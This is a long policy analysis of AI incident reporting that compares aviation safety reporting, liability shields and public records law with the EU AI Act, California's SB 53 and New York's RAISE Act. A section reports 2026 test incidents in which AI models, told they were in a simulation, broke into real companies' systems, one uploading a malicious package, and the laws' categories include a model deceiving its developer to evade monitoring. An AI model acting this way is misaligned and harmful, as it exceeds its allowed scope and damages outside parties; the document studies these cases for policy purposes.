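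For AI developers, the closest match to an indicator is a jailbreak. Daniel told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that CISA 2015 already covers much of what companies need to share about AI. He also said the Act would benefit from new definitions, for example to include distillation attacks. The Act would be a poor fit for a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, because no one has attacked a computer system. That incident seems closer to the subject of a CIRCIA report, in which an organization describes its own failure.

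CRS also raises the possibility of requiring some sharing under CISA 2015, perhaps by cybersecurity firms and cloud providers, which see attacks on many customers at once. AI hosts are in a similar position. A requirement would reduce dependence on one or two generous participants, but it would also send more indicators to recipients who already have trouble finding the ones they need.

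## Liability shields and the aviation reporting system

CISA 2015 blocks lawsuits against companies for sharing information about cyberattacks, while CIRCIA keeps the reports it requires out of court. People call both protections "liability shields" and use the same term for at least four others. US aviation law combines several of these protections and has relied on some for half a century.

### Six protections

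Suppose a chatbot tells a user to double the dose of a heart drug, and the user collapses but survives. The developer sends a safety agency a report of the incident, and the user then sues.

| Protection | What it does for the developer | What others can still do | Where US law uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity for sharing | Blocks a suit over the disclosure itself, such as a claim for breach of confidence | Sue over the advice | CISA 2015 |
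| Ban on use as evidence | Keeps the report out of the trial | Prove the same facts from chat logs and testimony | Reports by the aviation accident board |
| No admission | Lets the developer report the event and still deny fault | Use the report as evidence, if no other rule prevents it | Medical device reports |
| Limit on enforcement | Stops the agency from using the report to penalize the developer | Sue, or bring a case through another agency | Airline flight data |
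| Public records exemption | Stops journalists and competitors from getting the report from the agency | Demand the developer's own records in a lawsuit | Voluntary aviation safety reports |
| Preserved legal privilege | Lets the developer show the agency its lawyers' analysis and still withhold it in court | Get the underlying facts from other records | CISA 2015 |

Legal privilege lets a client refuse to reveal confidential advice from a lawyer, but the client usually loses that right by showing the advice to an outsider. Most US courts apply this rule even when the outsider is a government agency. A developer whose lawyers have investigated the overdose therefore has a reason to keep their analysis from the agency, unless a statute preserves the privilege.

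None of the six gives the developer immunity for the harm itself. Congress has granted that kind of immunity in a few industries. Under a 1986 law, for example, people injured by a vaccine generally have to seek compensation from a public fund first, and they can't sue the manufacturer over the vaccine's design. A reporting law only has to keep the report from making the developer's position worse.

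Even that is difficult, because a report can alert people who didn't know that the chatbot had harmed them. A lawyer who has read the report knows which chat logs to ask for, so banning its use as evidence doesn't solve this problem. Keeping the report confidential does, but is worse for the public.

### Accidents: a strict duty

Aircraft operators must report the most serious events. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires them to report any accident immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates crashes. An event is an accident if it causes a death, a serious injury, or substantial damage to the aircraft. The regulation defines these terms precisely. For example, serious injuries include any that put someone in the hospital for more than 48 hours,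 but not a simple fracture of a finger.

The duty also covers a list of serious incidents, including some near misses. For example, an airline must notify the NTSB of a runway incursion if a crew had to act immediately to avoid a collision. A law can therefore require reports of near misses without requiring reports of everything that might have gone wrong, if it ties the duty to something observable. After an accident or a listed incident, the operator must preserve the recordings and its internal documents about the event. It must file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but it has to file one for an incident only if the NTSB asks.

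The best-known protection here covers the NTSB's conclusions. The U.S. Code bars any part of a Board accident report from evidence in a civil suit for damages. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* limits this ban to the report that gives the Board's determinations, including the probable cause, and excludes the investigators' factual reports from it. An injured passenger's lawyer can therefore show a jury what investigators measured in the wreckage, but not what the Board determined to be the probable cause.

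The boundary can be hard to draw. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in Washington State in which the judge excluded a Board report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. The party opposing exclusion had argued that factual information from an investigation is admissible.

The ban covers "a report of the Board," so it doesn't clearly protect the form that the airline itself must file. Railroads are better protected, because the U.S. Code's *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages* bars anyone from using a railroad's own required accident report in a damages suit over that accident.

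### Near misses: reports to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, began a voluntary reporting program the following April. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to the FAA, because it could suspend their licenses. In August 1975 the FAA agreed that NASA would receive the reports instead. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works.

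Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction, climbs above her assigned altitude, and reports it to NASA. NASA stamps the strip of the form that carries her name and returns it to her as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Analysts remove anything else that could identify her or others involved. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA passes on the anonymous version at once. The FAA has promised not to ask for the original, and a regulation prohibits it from using the report in an enforcement action.

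The FAA can still open a case if it learns of her mistake in another way, for example from radar. It may then find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her license if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacks the competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
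- She sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

She keeps the stamped strip to prove she met the deadline. But the finding stays on her record, so she can't count on the waiver again for five years.

ASRS's confidentiality covers reports of mistakes that could have caused an accident, but not reports of accidents or crimes. NASA asks people not to submit those, and if they do, it forwards the reports to the responsible agencies with the names attached.

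Airline employees can also report through their own company under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). A committee of managers, union representatives and FAA officials decides whether to accept each report. An accepted report can't be the basis for discipline, but the committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, suspected crimes or deliberate falsehoods.

### Flight data in exchange for protection

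These reports depend on someone noticing a problem and deciding to write about it. Airlines can also collect the data that aircraft record on routine flights and search it for signs of trouble, such as unusually steep descents. The FAA began testing such programs with volunteer airlines in 1995. Airlines and pilots' associations liked them, but said they would stop participating unless the FAA adopted a formal rule against using the data to punish them.

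The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) doesn't require any airline to analyze its flight data. An airline that wants protection must submit a plan for approval, send the FAA aggregate data and report each correction it makes. In return, the FAA may not use the data against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. If the airline doesn't correct a problem that the data reveal, the FAA can withdraw its approval of the plan, and data collected after that aren't protected.

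The threat to stop participating was partly a bargaining position, so it doesn't prove that the programs would have collapsed without the rule. But the FAA believed it couldn't get the data from any other source, and the rule let it obtain aggregate data without taking custody of records from individual flights. A similar rule for AI could protect incident reports on the condition that developers also supply usage figures, which the agency would need to calculate incident rates.

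### Why volunteers get more protection

A further set of rules, Part 193, lets the FAA keep safety information secret. Congress authorized the rules in 1996 to encourage people to volunteer information, according to the FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information*. The FAA has applied them to data from approved flight-data programs.

Under Part 193 of the federal aviation regulations, *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information*, the FAA refuses public records requests for information once it finds that people provide it voluntarily and that disclosure would discourage them from doing so. If someone subpoenas the information, the FAA releases it only with the submitter's agreement or under a court order. The FAA may still disclose it to investigate a crime or to correct a danger that nobody has fixed. Part 193 does not limit enforcement, so the flight-data rule has to limit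 it separately.

Under Part 193, information does not count as voluntary if a statute, regulation or contract requires it. A new duty could therefore remove a protection. If Congress required every airline to submit the flight data it now volunteers, Part 193 would no longer cover the data, and Congress would have to protect them in another way.

The reason for this distinction is that volunteers need encouragement to report, while people under a duty have to report anyway. But a company that has to report can still put less effort into finding problems and write as little as possible. Required reports may therefore need some protection too, and Congress has occasionally provided it, for example for railroads and in CIRCIA.

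In 2024 Congress barred the FAA from publishing information that companies submit in developing or running a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards. The bar applies even if a regulation requires the system. The FAA may still publish the information after removing everything likely to identify the submitter, so the public can learn about the hazard.

### A public records puzzle

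General US law on public records also long favored those who gave the government information voluntarily. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents from a federal agency, but it exempts confidential commercial information. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a public interest group had requested safety reports that the nuclear industry's own institute gave to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission not release them.

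The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that an agency may withhold commercial information that a company has volunteered if the company wouldn't customarily publish it. For information that a company had to submit, the court kept an older and stricter test, under which the agency generally had to show that disclosure would make such information harder to obtain in future or cause the company substantial competitive harm. An agency could therefore withhold a volunteered safety report that it would have had to release if the law had required the company to submit it.

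The group objected that agencies and companies could avoid public scrutiny by agreeing to treat submissions as voluntary, even when the agency had the power to demand them. The court answered that the Act doesn't require agencies to use their powers in the way that gives the public the most information.

The Supreme Court changed the test for confidential commercial information in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamp payments. The Court held that the government could withhold such information without showing that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance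 is always necessary.

*Argus Leader* reduced the advantage of volunteering information, because an agency can now withhold many required submissions on grounds similar to those for voluntary ones. The public may also learn nothing from reports that developers must file with the government. A legislature that wants AI incident reports to be public should say so in the statute and specify which details the agency must remove. If developers know from the start that the agency will publish a report, they will have trouble claiming they submitted it in confidence.

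### The European alternative

The EU covers both mandatory and voluntary aviation reports in one law, Regulation 376/2014. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and certain other professionals must report listed events that may pose a significant safety risk, normally within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to notify the national authority. Anyone in the industry can voluntarily report other hazards.

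The main protections cover both kinds of report. Authorities may use the information only to maintain or improve aviation safety, not to assign blame or liability. Employers may not punish staff for what they report. Member states must generally not bring proceedings over an unintentional violation they know about only from a report. These protections don't cover willful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of risk, and the regulation leaves national criminal law in place.

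This design avoids the main weakness of Part 193, since a pilot doesn't lose protection when the EU adds an event to the mandatory list. But it keeps a great deal from the public. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against Dutch broadcasters that wanted information about reports related to Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile destroyed over Ukraine in 2014. It held that the regulation gave neither the public nor the media a right to the information in any form.

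### What the reports counted before the Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, a US Army helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Investigators later searched several reporting systems for earlier warnings about airplanes and helicopters near the airport. The table gives the counts from the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

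| System | Must people report? | Period | Reports related to the airport | Of these, close calls between airplanes and helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP (pilots) | No | February 2020 to October 2024 | 16,116 | 85 |
| Controllers' voluntary program | No | January 2011 to August 2023 | 520 | 26 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Yes | March 2013 to March 2024 | 172,518 | 90 |
| ASRS | No | 1988 to 2024 | Not given | 33 |
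| Army near-miss reports | No | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers don't show how often aircraft came dangerously close. One event can appear in several systems, and each has its own rules about what to report. Controllers filed far more mandatory reports than voluntary ones, but only a tiny share concerned helicopters. Even mandatory reports give an incomplete count if employees fear their managers. A former tower staff member told investigators that controllers often failed to report aircraft that came too close together, and that managers discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad."

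Between October 2021 and December 2024, radar recorded 15,214 occasions when a commercial airplane and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. That is about 4,700 a year, while pilots were filing about 18 ASAP reports a year on close calls with helicopters. The airport handled 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings in that period, so about 1.6% of them involved an approach this close. In 85 cases, or about one in 11,000 takeoffs and landings, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

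Most of these encounters were not near misses in the ordinary sense. Pilots may fly this close if they can see the other aircraft and agree to stay clear of it, and the radar counts don't show which encounters involved such an agreement. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters in March 2025 that the data came from "a voluntary safety reporting system that FAA could have used any time" (FlightGlobal). Airlines take part in that system voluntarily, but the 15,214 encounters came from radar, not from voluntary reports.

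Even a rate with an accurate denominator can mislead. Airliners carry a system that orders the pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems imminent, but it withholds these orders when a descending airplane is less than 900 feet above the ground. The count of orders near this airport therefore left out the most dangerous part of the approach, and the collision happened at about 278 feet. By this measure the airport looked safer than average, with 13.9 orders per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationally.

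### Who could see the warnings

The government's voluntary Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) combines protected data from airlines with public and government records. It grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. Its contractor removes identifying details and gives participants summaries. By the time of the collision, the program had access to hundreds of thousands of safety reports and digital data from more than 32 million flights.

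The organizations involved in the collision had very different access to safety data. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, contributed to ASIAS and could see its summaries, but had no access to the radar systems that tracked how close aircraft came to each other. It also had to wait three to six months for its own submissions to appear. The Army didn't take part in ASIAS and didn't ask the FAA for data. Defense Department policy required the Army to have a program for analyzing flight data, but the program had no funding, so the requirement gave the Army no data.

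The FAA's air traffic organization had access to nearly all the data, including radar, and still missed the danger. Its automated system flagged 874 encounters near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025 for review. Reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the encounters as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls.

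The tower's controllers had seen the problem years earlier. After a near-collision in the same area in 2013, a working group proposed moving or removing the helicopter route beside the airport, but the FAA did neither. The FAA also rejected a proposal to mark danger areas on the helicopter chart, saying that such "hotspots" were for movements on the ground. The published routes left only about 75 feet between a helicopter over the riverbank and an airplane descending normally to the runway. Anyone could have worked this out from the charts, without access to confidential reports.

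In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) told Congress that the Board had concluded that limited access to the data, and limited use of them, made it harder for industry and government to see the danger. The Board's other main conclusion about data was that the FAA's air traffic organization had the data and repeated opportunities to recognize the risk, but its own analysis failed. Investigators knew which kind of accident to look for when they searched the records, an advantage nobody had beforehand. The working group's proposals are better evidence that the FAA could have acted, because they came years before the collision.

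Better access would probably have helped some operators. Helicopters often triggered collision warnings in airliners without the helicopter crews knowing. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning about its part in such events. FAA regulations already require a company that identifies a hazard to tell others who could address it, but this duty doesn't help if the company hasn't recognized the hazard. Price (2026) noted in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the FAA's guidance for its own air traffic organization contained no comparable instruction to share hazard information with outsiders.

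Airlines contribute data because it is kept confidential, but that confidentiality also restricts accident investigators. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB may ask ASIAS only for information related to specific US airline accidents. The program's board must approve each request, and the NTSB can't publish what it receives without the board's approval. Separately, the FAA stopped updating its public database of near midair collisions in 2021 because of a software change.

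The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters, and promptly notify the aircraft operators involved. An AI regulator could similarly publish counts based on fixed criteria while keeping individual accounts confidential. But it would also need people with the time and authority to act on the counts.

### Shields and accountability

AI companies have growing reasons to fear their own records. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. The eight claim that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections."

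The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. According to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards.

An internal report that a chatbot had encouraged a user's delusions would help either investigation by showing what the company knew and when. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise staff to write less down. British Columbia's suit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting shows how disclosure can increase a company's legal risk. The province would have had difficulty arguing that OpenAI should have called the police if the company hadn't revealed that it had flagged and banned the shooter's account.

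Protections like aviation's would give AI companies only limited help in these cases. The ban on using NTSB reports applies to suits for damages, so a law with the same wording might not stop a state from using a report to seek penalties or a court order to change a product. One agency's promise not to use a report doesn't bind another agency unless a law makes it binding. And if a protection covers only the report, the FTC can still demand the chat logs and internal messages behind it.

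Congress could write a broader shield, but that would make some wrongdoing much harder to prove. Whether a company misled the public often depends on what it knew when it advertised its product. If a company could keep every document about an incident out of court by sending copies to a safety agency, it could warn the agency privately while still reassuring its customers. Injured users would lose evidence, and other users might not learn of the danger in time to avoid it.

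The comparison with pilots also has limits. ASRS mainly protects individuals who admit to unintentional mistakes, and a pilot shares the danger with the passengers. An AI company designs its product and profits from selling it, so a repeated failure may reflect a business decision rather than a mistake. The flight-data rule is a closer model because it protects companies as well as employees, but only while they correct the problems they find.

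An AI law could use the same condition. It could keep a prompt incident report out of court and stop the agency from basing a penalty on it, while leaving the original records available to investigators and injured users. The company would lose the protection if it had acted deliberately, left out important facts or failed to correct the fault. Developers would probably find this shield less attractive than full secrecy, and some would still report as little as they could. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models, which would give regulators evidence that doesn't depend on the company's willingness to report.

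## What current AI laws require and which barriers they remove

The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already require developers of frontier models to report some serious incidents to the government. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will do so from January 1, 2027. The laws differ greatly in what they count as an incident, and none clearly requires regular reporting of how much people use a model.

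| Duty | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, with its Code of Practice | Death, other serious harm, disrupted infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights law, serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | In force |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Similar harms from a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | No practical effect before December 2027 |
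| SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority for the 24-hour report | In force |
| RAISE Act | The same four kinds | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, or another suitable authority for the 24-hour report | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

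### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which the AI Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The developer must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information about them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days or specify what the report must contain.

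The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code, fills in both details. A company that signs it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, even indirectly. Harm to mental health counts, so the Code could cover a chatbot that encouraged a user's delusions until the user needed hospital treatment.

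The first report gives the dates, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. A later report must add a root cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs behind them. Of the duties in the table, this one requires companies to disclose the most about users' conversations. The company must also report any patterns it has found that are probably connected with the incident, including data on near misses. It does not have to report near misses that are unconnected with a serious incident.

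Under the Code, the final report is due 60 days after the company has "resolved" the incident, meaning that it has taken corrective measures, so a slow repair delays the full explanation. Until then, the company must send updates at least every four weeks. It may also add similar incidents to its report on the first one, which could leave some of them out of the count, as happened with summary reports to the FDA.

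Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* must monitor their models after release, but they can largely choose how. The code lists 11 possible methods, such as collecting user feedback, watching public forums and analyzing logs in ways that preserve privacy. If a signatory builds its own product on the model, it has to monitor the model inside that product. It doesn't have to obtain logs from other companies' products, though it must tell those companies and their users how to report incidents. If another company builds a product on Mistral Large through Azure, much of the record of the model's use could therefore stay with Microsoft and that company.

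Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Researchers can use this access to test whether a model will encourage delusions, but not to learn how often it has done so with real users.

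A company can refuse to sign the Code of Practice, as Meta did in July 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways. Such a company would still have to report serious incidents under Article 55, but it could argue that it isn't bound by the Code's exact deadlines or its provisions on near-miss data and evaluator access.

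Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. A developer can therefore tell the AI Office about a fault without telling its competitors, but Article 78 gives the public no right to read its report.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, left the duties in place.

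The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 72 requires companies that provide these systems to collect and analyze data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires the companies to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, but within 10 days after a death and within two days after a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

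The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, delays the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The regulation doesn't list Articles 72 and 73 among the provisions it delays, but they have almost nothing to apply to until those rules take effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) likewise describes the monitoring requirement as having a grace period.

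Many systems may stay outside the rules even after those dates. If a company put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act generally applies only if the system's design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A company that launches a recruitment tool in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore use it to screen applicants for years without a duty to report incidents.

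The Omnibus also weakened a requirement that would have made monitoring data easier to compare. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The European Union has replaced the template with guidance, due by September 2, 2027, so companies may follow different plans and record different things.

The Omnibus increased the authorities' access in another respect. It made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of AI in very large online platforms. When incident reporting for high-risk systems begins, these providers will report to the AI Office, which must pass the relevant information to a national authority.

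The AI Office can also ask these providers for information, either by simple request or by formal decision. A provider may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. If the request comes by formal decision, the provider must answer or face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The Office can also inspect premises, copy records and order a provider to keep data the Office needs to check compliance. This order resembles the preservation order in the ChatGPT copyright case, except that it comes from a regulator instead of a court, and the regulator uses the data only to enforce the AI Act.

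The AI Office can use these powers only when it has a duty to enforce. It could use them now to investigate a banned practice, but it can't yet use them to check monitoring under Article 72. It also can't use them to collect chat logs just to learn how people use AI. It has to state its purpose and legal basis.

### California and New York

California and New York use almost the same definition of a critical safety incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law, lists four kinds:

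- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

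A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A chatbot's advice to double the dose of a heart drug would clearly fall outside this definition. It would probably fall outside even if it killed 100 people, because bad medical advice isn't on the list.

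The fourth kind of incident comes closest to a near miss because it doesn't require anyone to be harmed. But the developer has to notice the deception and judge how much it increases catastrophic risk, so two companies could see similar behavior and disagree about whether to report it.

Both state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York will give them 72 hours after they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. The report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. Neither law requires the report to include the number of users, the conversation or a root cause analysis.

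Members of the public can report incidents as well. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the confidential portal that California already runs for reports from developers and the public. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also use it to submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The government learns from these summaries about systems that the public has never used, but they contain the companies' assessments, not records of events.

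The state agencies can't easily release the reports, which both laws exempt from public records requests. Instead, California's agency must publish yearly summaries from January 2027, and New York's from January 2028, with the incidents anonymized and combined. There are so few frontier developers that even an anonymous description could reveal the company involved, so the agencies may have to leave out much of what would make the summaries useful.

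Reports kept from the public can still be shared within government. California's agency may pass them to the governor, the legislature, federal authorities and other state agencies. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the new office to consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer's report might therefore reach the official who enforces the law against that developer. In aviation, NASA's role in the reporting system prevents this.

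*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new office will also have power to make rules. The office might use them to set more detailed reporting requirements, but it can't turn a law about catastrophic risk into a general system for monitoring chatbots.

### What the duties open and leave closed

In the table, "opens" means a law gets the data to an authority or removes the barrier to reporting. "Closed" means the data may stay with the company or the barrier remains.

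| | Article 55 and the Code | Articles 72 and 73, once they have effect | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | | | |
| Incident summaries | Opens | Opens | Opens, for extreme events only |
| Usage totals | Uncertain: a description of use, with no set figures | Uncertain: companies collect data but needn't send it regularly | Closed |
| Conversations | Opens the parts that explain an incident | Uncertain | Closed |
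| Near misses | Opens those connected with a serious incident | Closed | Closed, except for some deception by a model |
| **Barriers** | | | |
| Privacy law | Uncertain, especially for sensitive data | Uncertain, especially for sensitive data | Closed, though the reports need little personal data |
| Competition law | Opens reports to authorities; closed between rivals | The same | The same |
| Fear of liability | Closed | Closed | Closed |
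| Trade secrecy | Opens reports to authorities; closed to the public | The same | The same |

The two approaches treat privacy differently. California and New York avoid most of the problem by requiring very little information. If the federal Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, neither state could override it, but a developer can write the short statement they require without attaching a conversation.

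The EU requires more, and its requirements conflict with privacy law sooner. Article 55 can probably serve as a legal obligation under the GDPR when a company investigates an incident. But signatories to the Code must redact their reports to the extent other EU law requires, so the Code doesn't override privacy law. A report on a user's psychiatric crisis could therefore lose the details that explain the crisis.

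The Omnibus adopted the proposed Article 4a, which widens the AI Act's permission to process sensitive data for detecting and correcting bias. Under strict conditions, the permission now covers providers of AI systems and models in general, as well as the companies that use them. It doesn't require anyone to share data, and it doesn't extend to incident reports about health. But it shows that EU legislators can write an explicit exception to the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data.

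None of the laws offers much protection against lawsuits. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts whether that principle will hold in practice. New York's law gives private parties no new right to sue but preserves their existing rights. A plaintiff who can't get a report from the state could still ask the developer for its copy.

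Competition law does not stop a company from filing a report that it must send to a government agency. But these laws provide no way to get the warning to other developers. CIRCIA requires its agency to pass on anonymized warnings, but neither state AI law does. S. 5105, the Senate bill on AI safety information, would let developers warn one another directly but would not require them to.

The largest gap is in usage totals, the denominator of incident rates. The Code requires a developer to describe to the AI Office how people have used a model, and the Commission can request further information to check compliance. But no regular form collects the same totals from every company, so the AI Office would have to make separate requests before it could compare incident rates.

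### The 2026 test incidents

The laws had an early test between July 30 and September 9, 2026, when Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

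Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). UK government testers reported a separate incident involving a Claude model.

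On the published facts, SB 53 probably didn't require a report of any of these events. The law covers breaking into a company's network without human oversight, but only if it causes serious harm, and no account describes deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion. Deception of the developer could have qualified without any harm, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. Anthropic's own duty to report depended on that finding, though it published its reasoning. The RAISE Act wasn't yet in effect and uses the same definition of a reportable incident.

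The EU rules come closer to requiring a report. The Code expressly includes cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, so a signatory whose model broke into another company would have a strong reason to report it within five days. Anthropic and Google had signed the Code, but Meta hadn't. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity, so Meta could argue that a break-in counts only if it leads to one of the listed harms, such as serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights law. A break-in might count as a breach of fundamental rights law if the model reached personal data.

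A developer could also point out that the AI Act doesn't cover testing before a model's release. Tests in real-world conditions aren't exempt, but those are normally deliberate trials, and these models reached the real world by accident. The Code covers incidents over a model's "entire" lifecycle, which suggests that signatories should report these incidents even if the Act exempts them. The exemption wouldn't help a developer whose model was already on the market.

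Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any company filed one. The public learned about the incidents from announcements and confirmations that none of these laws clearly required. These disclosures are good evidence that companies will sometimes reveal embarrassing incidents without a legal duty to do so. They can't show how many incidents other developers found but didn't disclose, or whether Meta and Google would have said anything if Anthropic hadn't gone first.

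The organizations whose systems the models entered may also have had to report the intrusions. In the EU, for example, an organization generally has 72 hours to notify its data protection authority of a personal data breach that puts people at risk. But the organization may not know that an AI model was responsible, and the developer has the logs that would show it. The state would learn more about such events if SB 53 covered any unauthorized entry by a model into an outside system, whatever the damage. An observable event would then trigger the duty to report, as in the aviation rule on runway incursions.

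### Federal proposals

No federal law requires AI developers to report incidents of this kind. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed one in a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, and invited comments before a formal introduction (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The first part of the draft covers frontier AI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST office that tests models (US House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

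IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the draft's duties to report incidents, publish information and protect whistleblowers as very similar to those of the states. The draft's main addition is an audit twice a year by a specialized, state-licensed organization, which it would shield from liability. Audits could correct a weakness of self-reporting, because an auditor can look for incidents that a company missed or chose not to report. But the auditor's shield wouldn't by itself stop a plaintiff from using the developer's records.

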